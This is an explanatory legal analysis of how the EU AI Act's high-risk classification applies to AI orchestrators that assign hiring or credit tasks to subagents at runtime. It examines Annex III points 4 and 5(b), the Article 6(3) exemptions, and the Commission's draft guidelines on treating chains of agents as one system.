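# Runtime task assignment by AI orchestrators and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act

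## What is runtime task assignment, and why is it a problem for the AI Act?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Apart from bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is usually classed as high-risk because of the purpose intended by its provider, which is roughly the company that develops and markets it. For example, a program sold for sorting CVs is high-risk, but a calendar assistant is not.

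Runtime task assignment means choosing an AI agent's task while the system is running, rather than when a company designs or sells it. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a file system. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents, called subagents. If a general-purpose orchestrator assigns a subagent to rank job applicants, the system is doing work that the Act treats as high-risk, although perhaps nobody sold it for hiring. It is then unclear whose purpose counts, whether the hiring task was an intended use or a misuse that somebody should have foreseen, and which company has the provider's duties.

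### How an orchestrator hands out tasks

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gives one of the fuller public accounts of a working orchestrator in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). It describes Research, a feature that answers complex questions by searching the web and the user's connected documents.

When a user types a question, a lead agent (the orchestrator) plans an approach. It saves the plan to a separate memory because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and could lose the plan in a long session. It then creates subagents and writes each one instructions that specify an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagents search in parallel, evaluate what they find and return their findings. The lead agent merges these and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it creates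 more subagents or revises the plan. Otherwise, it passes the material to another agent that adds the citations, and the user receives the report.

Anthropic's engineers shaped this process with general guidance in the lead agent's prompt, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple factual question, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The lead agent wrote the subagents' tasks at runtime, so nobody could list them in advance by reading the code. When a tester asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, for example, the lead agent decided how to divide the work. Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple query. In another case, after the vague instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's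 work on current supply chains. Better prompts reduced such errors, but Anthropic still reports that agents with identical starting points can take completely different routes to an answer, and that small changes to the lead agent can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

Older multi-agent systems were easier to describe in advance, because their designers fixed the roles: one agent to write, say, and another to criticise. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a test of how well language models orchestrate, define the newer kind by the absence of such a fixed team. At each step *t* the orchestrator observes the state *s<sub>t</sub>* of the whole system and chooses an action according to its policy. When the action is to create a subagent *i*, the orchestrator fills in a configuration with four parts:

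φ<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub>, m<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>)

Here *r* is a description of the subagent's role, *m* the language model it runs on, *τ* the set of tools it may use, and *c* its local context, including the prompt for its subtask. A lawyer would look for the subagent's purpose in *r* and *c*, which are empty until the orchestrator writes them.

*AOrchestra* (2026), a framework for automating the creation of subagents, uses much the same four parts (instruction, context, tools, model). Its orchestrator never acts on the outside world and has only two tools, one to delegate and one to finish. Gao and colleagues similarly barred the main agent in their test from calling tools or answering the question itself. In designs like these, one component chooses the task and another, which had no part in the choice, performs it.

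An orchestrator may direct a large number of subagents. The Chinese developer Moonshot claims that its Kimi K2.5 model can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to figures collected in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). An ordinary office job would need far fewer, but a person could hardly read 300 instructions before the subagents acted on them.

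The same pattern is now used for general office work as well as research. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*, Cowork analyses a request, makes a plan, breaks complex work into subtasks where needed, coordinates parallel streams of work and delivers finished outputs. The user describes an outcome and comes back later for the result. Anthropic advertises subagent coordination as one of Cowork's key capabilities, along with reading and writing the user's local files.

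### The analyst post

Suppose a firm subscribes to a general-purpose orchestrator of this kind. Neither the vendor nor the firm has configured it for hiring. On Monday a manager types "fill the analyst post by Friday" and gives the orchestrator access to the mailbox that holds the applications. The orchestrator makes a plan and starts three subagents.

| Subagent | Instruction from the orchestrator | Data and tools | Result |
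|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Pull education, work history and skills out of each CV | The mailbox and a document reader | A table with one row per candidate |
| Ranking | Put the candidates in order of fit for the post | The table and the job advertisement | An ordered list |
| Rejection | Draft a letter to each candidate below the shortlist | The ordered list and an email editor | Unsent letters |

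The orchestrator merges the results into one message to the manager, with a shortlist at the top and the letters underneath.

This example is hypothetical, but each step in it has a counterpart in the documented systems. The manager asked the system to fill a post and never mentioned a ranking. The vendor's staff did not have this firm's vacancy, or perhaps any vacancy, in mind. The word "rank" first appears in an instruction that the orchestrator wrote. Given the same request, the orchestrator might instead have used one subagent to both read and rank the CVs, or added a fourth to look the candidates up on the web. If a bank clerk asked the same product to clear a backlog of loan applications, the orchestrator could similarly assign a subagent to score the applicants' credit.

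### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments (Article 3(1)). A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act applies to agents, also describes an intermediate category, the general-purpose AI system, which is built on such a model and can serve many purposes, either directly or inside other systems. The orchestrator in the example is a general-purpose AI system. The language model inside it is a general-purpose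 AI model, which has a separate set of obligations and cannot be high-risk under Article 6, because only systems can be.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient and the existing rules applicable, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. It says only "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different kinds of product, and it describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage". The answer mentions configurations that combine several agents, but does not discuss what happens to a system's classification when one agent gives another a new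 task. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, is monitoring developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The AI Act assigns responsibilities by role. A provider, under Article 3(3), is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm had built the orchestrator for its own staff, it would have been both. If the vendor licenses its language model from another company, that company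 is the provider of the model, a separate role from provider of the system.

The firm counts as a deployer of a candidate-ranking tool even though no one there decided to use one. The Commission's guidelines on a different part of the Act, the transparency duties in Article 50, give this reading some support. They were published in final form in November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that they treat as deployer whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for the manner of its actual use, which "does not necessarily require technical control". The firm fits that description well enough, since it chose the product, set the goal and opened the mailbox. This does not settle whether the system it deployed is high-risk.

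### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise the two ways a system can become high-risk under Article 6. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or is intended as a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Typical products are medical devices and lifts. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it falls into one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals. An office orchestrator is not a safety component, so only Article 6(2) matters for the analyst post. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) counts CV review and automated candidate ranking among the typical high-risk applications. Extracting data and drafting letters are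 less obvious cases.

Classifying a system as high-risk triggers the obligations in Articles 8 to 27 (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). The provider must manage risks over the system's whole life, control the quality of the data behind it, keep technical documentation and logs, supply instructions for use, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before marketing it, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against these requirements, and register the system in an EU database. Deployers have fewer obligations, chiefly to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversight.

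### When the duties begin, and the status of the guidelines

These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 and moved the date for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the remaining standards. A firm that filled its analyst post this way in 2026 would not yet face any of the high-risk duties, and a transitional rule covers systems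 already on the market when those duties begin. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the prohibitions, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties.

The Commission's guidelines on classification are late too. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and came out as a draft on 19 May. The consultation was to close on 23 June, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that it was extended to 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. On 12 November 2026, Legal 500 still called the text a draft.

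Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Even so, Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems against the Act, to use the guidelines as a benchmark. A provider that departs from them should have its reasons on file. The guidelines are of limited use for orchestrators because the chapter on general principles covers general-purpose AI systems but does not mention agents.

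### A purpose fixed before sale and a task chosen afterwards

Under Article 6(2), the provider classifies its AI system in advance. The provider decides what the system is for, describes that use in its documents, and checks whether that use is listed as high-risk. Market surveillance authorities supervise the result. This method suits a company that sells CV-ranking software, because the company knows what the software is for and can test it on CVs.

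Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that clearly separate human actors can divide the responsibility. All three assumptions are hard to apply to the analyst post. The three subagents did not exist when the vendor sold the product, the same product may have booked meeting rooms that morning, and nobody at either company chose to rank the candidates. Gardhouse and colleagues also say that general-purpose design makes an agent's context of use hard to determine beforehand, so consequential systems may escape the Act's core obligations.

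Runtime task assignment differs from ordinary chatbot use in who chooses the specific task. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking gives the chatbot's provider no more warning than the orchestrator's vendor had, but the recruiter chose the task, and a court can ask what the recruiter was entitled to do with the tool. The manager in the example chose only the broader task of filling a post. Ranking is such an ordinary part of filling a post that the difference may look small, and a court might well attribute the choice to rank candidates to the firm. That would be harder if the manager had typed "cut the department's costs by Friday" and a subagent had begun to score employees for dismissal.

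Runtime task assignment makes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems hard to apply. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that this works for a system such as a credit-scoring model, which a developer can test under fixed conditions, but fits agents poorly. The orchestrator's vendor would have to publish an accuracy figure for ranking analysts before any customer had asked for one, and by the same logic a figure for every other Annex III task the product might one day take on. If the product stayed out of the high-risk class simply because the vendor had not mentioned hiring, the vendor would owe no such figure, and candidates would be ranked by a system that nobody had assessed for that purpose.

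Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. In the analyst case, none of these documents has to mention candidates. The instruction to rank candidates appears only in the prompt the orchestrator wrote for its second subagent, after the manager had submitted the request.

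## Which hiring and credit tasks are high-risk?

Annex III is a closed list, so a use that is not on it cannot make a system high-risk under Article 6(2), however serious its effects, unless the Commission amends the list. Point 4 covers hiring and staff management, and point 5(b) covers the credit scoring of individuals. An orchestrator would be high-risk if its vendor intended it for any of these uses, but whether the vendor did is a separate question.

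### The wording of points 4 and 5(b)

Point 4(a) covers AI systems intended "for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". It specifically lists placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering job applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission regards these as examples, so other recruitment tasks can also qualify.

Point 4(b) applies once people are at work. It covers systems intended to make decisions affecting promotion, termination or the "terms of work-related relationships". It also covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. It applies to freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

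Point 5(b) covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud.

This wording comes from the draft guidelines, which predate the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

The European Commission interprets both parts of point 4 broadly. Recruitment begins with the search for possible applicants and ends when the employer has hired someone. Evaluating a candidate includes any assessment of suitability, merit or potential. The assessment counts if it "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by producing a shortlist, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. Under point 4(b), a decision can be an omission, such as a failure to promote, but it has to be significant, so allocating desks or lunch breaks doesn't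 count.

The draft guidelines give examples for each point, and the table below lists some of them. The last column contains systems that have an Annex III use but are not high-risk because of the exemption in Article 6(3).

| Point | High-risk | Outside the point | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a), recruitment | Ranking CVs against a job description; scoring answers in an online test; searching social media for candidates | Checking an advertisement for discriminatory wording; helping candidates to tailor their own CVs | Checking a lawyer's bar membership number; scheduling interviews |
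| 4(b), managing workers | Distributing a law firm's cases by associates' billing hours and email response times; setting drivers' pay by passenger ratings | Matching staff to free desks; planning business travel | Compiling attendance records into monthly reports |
| 5(b), credit | Scoring applicants for a consumer loan or mortgage | Explaining a credit application form; handling complaints about a loan decision; valuing collateral | No example given |

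Small differences in a task can change whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission considers a system that writes job descriptions exempt if a recruiter has already listed the tasks, qualifications and skills. If the system works out the required qualifications itself from a general description of the job, it is high-risk, because those requirements influence who can succeed. The firm in the analyst example already had a job advertisement. Without one, the orchestrator would have had to decide what an analyst needs to know in order to fill the post.

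Classification also depends on who uses the system. A tool that recommends changes to a candidate's CV is outside point 4(a) when the candidate controls it and the employer never sees the recommendations, even though it may well affect who gets an interview.

### Allocating work to people and to software

Assigning tasks to subagents at runtime is not in itself an Annex III use. Point 4(b) includes the words "allocate tasks", but it concerns people in work-related relationships, and a subagent is software with no such relationship. The European Commission explains the point by the effect that assignments have on careers and income. For example, a person who always gets the dull work may never be promoted.

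A task could become high-risk if the orchestrator also gave work to staff. Suppose it needs a colleague to check the shortlist and picks the person who usually answers emails fastest. This allocation would fall within point 4(b), because response times are behaviour, as are punctuality, acceptance rates and performance ratings. Picking whoever is free that afternoon would not, because availability is a neutral criterion, as are location and required qualifications such as a forklift permit.

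An orchestrator can also fall under point 4(b) without allocating any work. A subagent that scores employees for dismissal, as in the earlier cost-cutting example, supports termination decisions. A subagent that reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end would be exempt if it makes no judgement and suggests no decision.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a system that has an Annex III use but does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions and must not profile people. The provider makes this assessment itself and, according to the European Commission, must document it before marketing the system and register the system in the EU database.

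The Commission wants the exemption's conditions read narrowly because the exemption limits rules that protect fundamental rights. But the Commission does not add a separate test of harm. A system that meets one of the conditions and does not profile people is exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

Narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates, according to Recital 53 in the Act's explanatory preamble. A system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for would qualify because it does not judge the pupils. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them, would not qualify.

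**Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A person must have finished the work and reached a result, which the system may refine but not replace. In the European Commission's example, managers at a consultancy decide on promotions, assign ratings and write their reports. An AI assistant then tidies the language and flags possibly biased wording. If the assistant returned a substantially different evaluation, the condition would no longer be met.

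**Detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from them.** An employer might use such a system to check anonymised records of past hiring for bias. This condition allows the system a larger role than the others do, because a reviewer who sees a discrepancy might change the original decision. But the human assessment must be complete before the system examines it, and the system may not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. It also may not derive criteria from old decisions and apply them to new cases.

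A **preparatory task** is work done before an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files. For a decision on public benefits, a system could give the official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, but it could not recommend an outcome in the individual case. A narrow procedural task can also take place during the assessment, and some tasks meet both conditions.

### The profiling exception

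A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if its task is narrow or preparatory. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. An AI system's processing is always automated, so a provider has to check whether the system processes personal data and whether it does so to evaluate personal aspects of an individual.

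Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. The European Commission also gives the example of a customs system that uses container numbers, routes and similar data to assess whether goods comply with border rules. This is a risk assessment of goods rather than people, so it is not profiling.

Profiling can disqualify a system from the exemption from high-risk classification even when the people profiled are not the job applicants. In another of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. The search for deviations might meet a condition of the exemption, but the system does not qualify because it profiles the recruiters.

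This may explain why the draft has no example of an exempt system under point 5(b). Assessing whether a person can and will repay a loan means evaluating their economic situation and reliability, and it is hard to think of a system that does this without profiling.

### The analyst post, one subtask at a time

These rules treat the subagents' tasks in the analyst example quite differently. The results below assume that a separate system performs each task. They do not settle how to classify the orchestrator as a whole, because a component can lose the exemption when it belongs to a larger system.

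**Extracting CV fields** probably qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission exempts a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. It also accepts converting file formats and putting degrees into standard categories, provided the system attaches no evaluative weight to them.

Whether a task is high-risk depends heavily on the orchestrator's exact instruction. A subagent told to "list each candidate's previous jobs" extracts facts from the CV. One told to "list each candidate's relevant experience" has to decide what is relevant, and one told to "summarise each candidate's strengths" has to make an assessment. The Commission treats competence profiles that affect shortlisting as high-risk, and a column headed "strengths" could easily become one. The exemption has no separate test for accuracy, even though a subagent that regularly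 misread foreign degrees could seriously harm some candidates.

**Removing duplicates** is a subtask an orchestrator might well add to the original three if several candidates had applied twice. Recital 53 explicitly mentions detecting duplicates. In an example about visa files, the Commission accepts a system that marks exact duplicates, provided it does not hide or filter out documents. Marking two identical CVs should therefore be safe, though deleting one is slightly riskier. If a candidate has sent two different versions and the subagent keeps the one it rates higher, it has made a judgement about the application.

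**Ranking** the candidates is high-risk and meets none of the four conditions for exemption. The European Commission's list of high-risk systems includes a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a "top 5 candidates" list, which is almost exactly what the second subagent did. The Commission excludes scores and rankings from narrow procedural tasks. No person had ranked the candidates beforehand, so there was no human result to improve, and there were no past decisions to audit. The ranking was also not preparatory, because it evaluated the specific candidates in front of the manager.

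Even if one of the conditions had been met, the exemption would not have applied, because ranking people by their fitness for a job is profiling. The subagent used their personal data to judge how well they would perform a task.

The task would probably still be high-risk if the manager had supplied the criteria. In another example, recruiters enter the required years of experience, technical skills and education, and a system searches for matching people and produces a shortlist. The Commission also considers this high-risk, with no exemption, because the system filters the candidates.

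**Drafting rejections** is harder to classify, and the Commission gives no example of it. Its closest example is an email acknowledging an application, which is exempt as a narrow procedural task because it cannot affect the candidate's chances. If the manager had already chosen whom to reject, a subagent that put the names into a standard letter would be doing a similar task.

In the analyst example, however, the manager had not chosen anyone, so the condition for improving completed human work does not apply. The subagent could still be performing a narrow procedural task if it only copied names from the list. But to write a letter with reasons ("we were looking for more experience in forecasting"), it would have to compare the candidate with the job, which is an evaluation and probably profiling.

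### When a human makes the final decision

The ranking subagent remains high-risk even though the orchestrator had rejected nobody, the letters were unsent, and the manager could open every CV and reorder the list. The European Commission asks whether a system's intended purpose includes an Annex III use. The subagent's purpose is to rank candidates, whether or not the manager follows its ranking.

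Several of the draft's high-risk examples involve human decision-makers. Recruiters who use the CV-ranking tool can override it, but its scores are a primary input to their decision. In another example, on background checks, a person formally reviews the results, but candidates flagged as "high risk" may be excluded before anyone opens their file. Under point 4(b), a system can also count as making decisions when a person makes them but relies significantly on its output.

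The law firm note in Legal 500 is more cautious. It says that having a human formally make the final decision "will not necessarily prevent" high-risk status, and that the key consideration is the system's actual influence on employment decisions. This fairly summarizes the exemption, but the Commission's test for an Annex III use comes first and depends on the system's purpose. Influence matters mainly when a provider then claims that its system only does procedural or preparatory work.

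Human review can support a claim to exemption. In the Commission's examples on public benefits, a system that summarises medical reports is exempt, partly because the official has to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the manager had to check the extracted table against the original CVs, the extraction subagent would have a somewhat stronger case for exemption. The same check would not exempt the ranking subagent, because adding a human reviewer is not enough on its own. Article 14 already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if providing that oversight exempted a system from the other requirements.

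### Payment terms for a customer

Credit tasks raise a further problem because point 5(b) applies only to natural persons (human beings, not companies). Suppose a clerk at an electricity supplier asks an orchestrator to "set payment terms for customer 4417". The orchestrator tells a subagent to find out whether the customer is likely to pay on time and recommend either 30 days' credit or payment in advance.

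The subagent is assessing creditworthiness, which the European Commission defines as the ability and willingness to pay for services or repay credit. The supplier does not have to be a bank. Point 5(b) would not cover a system used only for pricing, even if it relied on a credit score from elsewhere, but it does cover a system that both assesses the customer and sets the price. The subagent's recommendation seems closer to the combined case. Whether point 5(b) applies then depends on who customer 4417 is.

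If the customer is a limited company and the subagent reads its accounts and balance sheet, the task falls outside point 5(b). The Commission extends this exclusion to an owner who backs a loan to the company, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. The subagent could then apparently read the owner's bank statements without bringing the task under point 5(b). If it read the same statements to set terms for her household account, the task would fall under point 5(b).

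If the customer is a florist trading under her own name, whether point 5(b) applies depends on the data used. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, even in their commercial activity, but says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person when it uses only business data. A subagent that looked only at the shop's turnover and past electricity bills would therefore fall outside point 5(b).

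If the shop is new and has few records, the orchestrator might start another subagent to look up the florist's personal credit history. The task would then become high-risk, even though the clerk's request has not changed and the clerk may not know about the second search. The distinction between business and personal credit is also hard to apply to real records, since a sole trader may well use one bank account for both the shop and the household.

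If the customer is a household, the task falls under point 5(b). Recital 58 mentions electricity as an essential private service, along with housing and telecommunications. The European Commission limits point 5(b) to decisions about essential services and access to financial resources, although the point's wording contains no such limit. It includes ordinary loans, mortgages and credit cards, but not premium credit cards or travel loans. A travel agency that used the same orchestrator to offer a customer instalments on a holiday might therefore fall outside the point.

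Under the exception for fraud, two subagents working on the same account could also be classified differently. A subagent that checks whether a bank statement is forged is outside point 5(b) if its main purpose is to detect fraud, even if another subagent uses its findings to assess the customer.

However, a provider cannot classify its product one customer at a time. If it intends a system to assess natural persons, the system is within point 5(b) even if most of the customers are companies. The same applies to a system intended for both essential and non-essential services. A provider that claims its system is only for non-essential services must demonstrate this to the market surveillance authority. The clerk's request contained only an account number, so it was not clear whether customer 4417 was a company, a florist or a household until a subagent opened the file.

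## Is a chain of agents one AI system or several?

How much of the work on the analyst post is high-risk may depend on whether the three subagents count as one AI system or several. If each is a separate system intended for its own task, only the ranking is clearly high-risk, while extraction is probably exempt and the rejection letters might be. If the subagents form one system intended for hiring, the whole system is high-risk because it ranks job applicants.

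Whether the chain counts as one system or several matters even more if the orchestrator divides the ranking itself among subagents. For example, one subagent might record whether each candidate has the required degree, another might count years of experience, and a third might look for the software named in the advertisement. An ordinary spreadsheet then adds up the points. A provider could argue that each subagent performs a narrow procedural task and evaluates no one, even though together they rank the candidates.

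The Act defines an AI system without specifying where one system ends and another begins. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance study that predates the European Commission's draft guidelines, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that the rules for an agent depend on its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects, rather than on its internal architecture. They describe a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails, and they class the whole agent as high-risk. The Commission reaches a similar result in paragraph 75 of its draft.

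### When several systems count as one

Under paragraph 75, the European Commission treats several AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system if either their combined intended purpose or their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The three subagents that check degrees, experience and software would therefore count as one system if the manager drew up the shortlist from their total, even if nobody had planned a combined purpose.

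The aim is to stop providers from avoiding high-risk status by splitting a system into parts. A company that sold the degree checker, the experience counter and the software checker as three products to be used together would not avoid that status.

The Commission then classifies the combined system. If the components are "configured as intended to be used" for an Annex III use, the whole system is high-risk. A module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the overall system's configuration and functioning influence key aspects of the decisions. The same principle applies to agentic AI systems that coordinate through linked actions, but only if the actions or components together "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

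Because of this last condition, an orchestrator whose subagents book travel and format slides isn't high-risk merely because it has subagents. The law firm Arthur Cox includes the condition in its summary of the draft. Gowling WLG, another law firm, states the rule more broadly and tells businesses that they must assess multi-agent or orchestrated environments "end-to-end". This is sensible advice for an assessment, since a provider can hardly tell what the linked actions achieve without looking at all of them, but it doesn't mean that every such environment is high-risk.

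The draft is less clear about how much influence is "material". Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. A ranked shortlist clearly affects the substance. It is harder to tell whether a table of candidates' previous jobs does, especially if the subagent has left something out.

For hiring and credit, the profiling exception often makes the special rule on modules unnecessary. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that recruitment and credit systems usually profile people in some way. The outcome then depends on whether the extraction and ranking subagents count as one system. If they do, that system profiles the candidates and cannot use the exemption, even without the special rule.

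### Components that remain separate

Paragraph 76 limits the single-system rule. A procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. A component falls outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is genuinely separable, is put into service independently, and doesn't contribute to a high-risk purpose. Unlike the provider of such a component, the provider of an exempt one must still document its assessment and register the system.

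The European Commission doesn't define "genuinely separable" in these paragraphs. Possible tests are whether a component works without the rest of the system, whether the rest works without it, and whether anyone supplies it on its own. The extraction subagent might pass the first two, since it could fill in a table for any purpose and the ranking subagent could read the CVs directly. But it would still fail the condition about feeding outputs, because the ranking subagent works from the extraction subagent's table.

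This condition is strict because a preparatory task is meant to provide input for a later assessment. The Commission describes indexing and linking as adding structure to the inputs for that assessment. Read literally, paragraph 76 could remove much of the exemption for preparatory work.

It may help to ask who or what receives the subagent's output. If the manager reads the extracted table and ranks the candidates herself, the subagent has done preparatory work for a human assessment. If another subagent uses the table to rank them, any error in the table can affect the ranking before the manager sees it. The Commission doesn't draw this distinction explicitly, but under it the preparatory exemption would still cover some cases.

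The rejection subagent runs after the ranking and so does not affect it. If it only copied names into a standard letter, its exemption would depend mainly on whether it could be treated as a separate system. The argument for that would be good if it were a mail program the firm had bought separately, but weaker if the orchestrator had created it for this vacancy and discarded it afterwards.

A vendor would also struggle to claim an exemption for a subagent that didn't yet exist. Before sale, the vendor must document an assessment of the subagent's intended purpose, the exemption condition it meets and the absence of profiling. The vendor could perhaps do this for a fixed type of extraction subagent, provided that it also prevented the orchestrator from giving that subagent evaluative instructions, but it couldn't do so for a task that the orchestrator invented at runtime.

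### The problem with paragraph 90

Paragraph 90 concerns systems that meet one of the exemption's four conditions. The European Commission denies them the exemption if they belong to a complex system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision in a high-risk use. An alternative ground for denial is that the system is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". This ground doesn't mention influence on a decision or a high-risk purpose so, read literally, it removes the exemption from any component of an agentic system.

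Suppose a firm's recruiters read and rank every application themselves, and use an orchestrator only to schedule interviews and acknowledge emails. The Commission considers both tasks exempt when separate systems perform them. Under paragraph 75 they should remain exempt, because neither affects who gets the job. Read literally, paragraph 90 would make both high-risk because an agent coordinates them.

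Even this reading wouldn't make every agentic system high-risk. The exemption matters only to systems that already have an Annex III use, so a subagent that formats sales slides would be unaffected.

Three reasons support reading paragraph 90 together with paragraphs 75 and 76. First, paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, not agents. It appears to mean paragraph 75, and if so, it is probably a shortened version of that paragraph's rule, with the same conditions. Second, if paragraph 90 were a blanket exclusion, separable parts of agentic systems would lose the exemption that paragraph 76 offers them. Third, Article 6(3) contains an exception for profiling but none for agents, and non-binding guidelines cannot add one.

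The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas seems to read the draft this way. In its summary, a system loses the exemption when it is part of a more complex system, including an agentic one, whose combined outputs materially influence an individual decision.

The word "or" and the Commission's view that exemptions should be narrow still support the literal reading. The Commission might have thought agentic systems too unpredictable to exempt piece by piece, although it doesn't give that reason. Careless drafting is a more likely explanation. The final text could remove the problem by changing "or where" to "including where" and correcting the cross-reference.

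### A chain assembled at runtime

The phrase "configured as intended to be used" in paragraph 75 is easy to apply to a fixed chain. If the vendor sells a hiring template with subagents for extraction, ranking and rejection, it has configured them for recruitment. In the analyst example, by contrast, only the orchestrator chose the combination.

On a narrow reading, somebody must have chosen the configuration in advance. The European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the provider's intended purpose, which the provider has to assess in advance. A vendor can't test a chain that its orchestrator will first assemble six months later. The concern about circumvention also fits this reading, since it is about avoidance "by system design". A vendor whose orchestrator happens to divide a hiring task into three parts hasn't necessarily designed anything to avoid the Act.

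On a broad reading, the orchestrator's own configuration counts too. Paragraph 75 covers joint outputs as well as combined purposes, and agents produce joint outputs only when the system runs. The Commission also refers to the system's "functioning" and to agents that coordinate through linked actions, which suggests that it considers what the agents actually do. Otherwise, a vendor could delete its hiring template and rely on the orchestrator to recreate the same three subagents whenever a customer asked, leaving candidates no better protected than before.

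The broad reading is hard to reconcile with classification before sale, because a product's classification can't change each time it switches from ranking applicants to booking meeting rooms. If every chain that an orchestrator might assemble counts, the vendor has to treat the product as high-risk from the start. Almost any capable general-purpose orchestrator would then be high-risk, and the word "intended" in paragraph 75 would have little effect.

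Paragraph 75 seems best read to mean that joint outputs can make a chain of agents one system, regardless of who assembled it, but that this system is high-risk only if its provider intended an Annex III use. The sentence that defines the single system doesn't require any configuration in advance. On this reading, splitting up the work would not hide a hiring purpose, but an orchestrator's prompt to a subagent would not make hiring one of the vendor's intended uses. A vendor that describes its product very broadly may still have included hiring among those uses.

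### The analyst post with one provider

In the original example, the vendor supplies the orchestrator and all three subagents as one product. The subagents may be the same language model with different prompts, and nobody sells them separately. The product is therefore probably one AI system even without paragraph 75.

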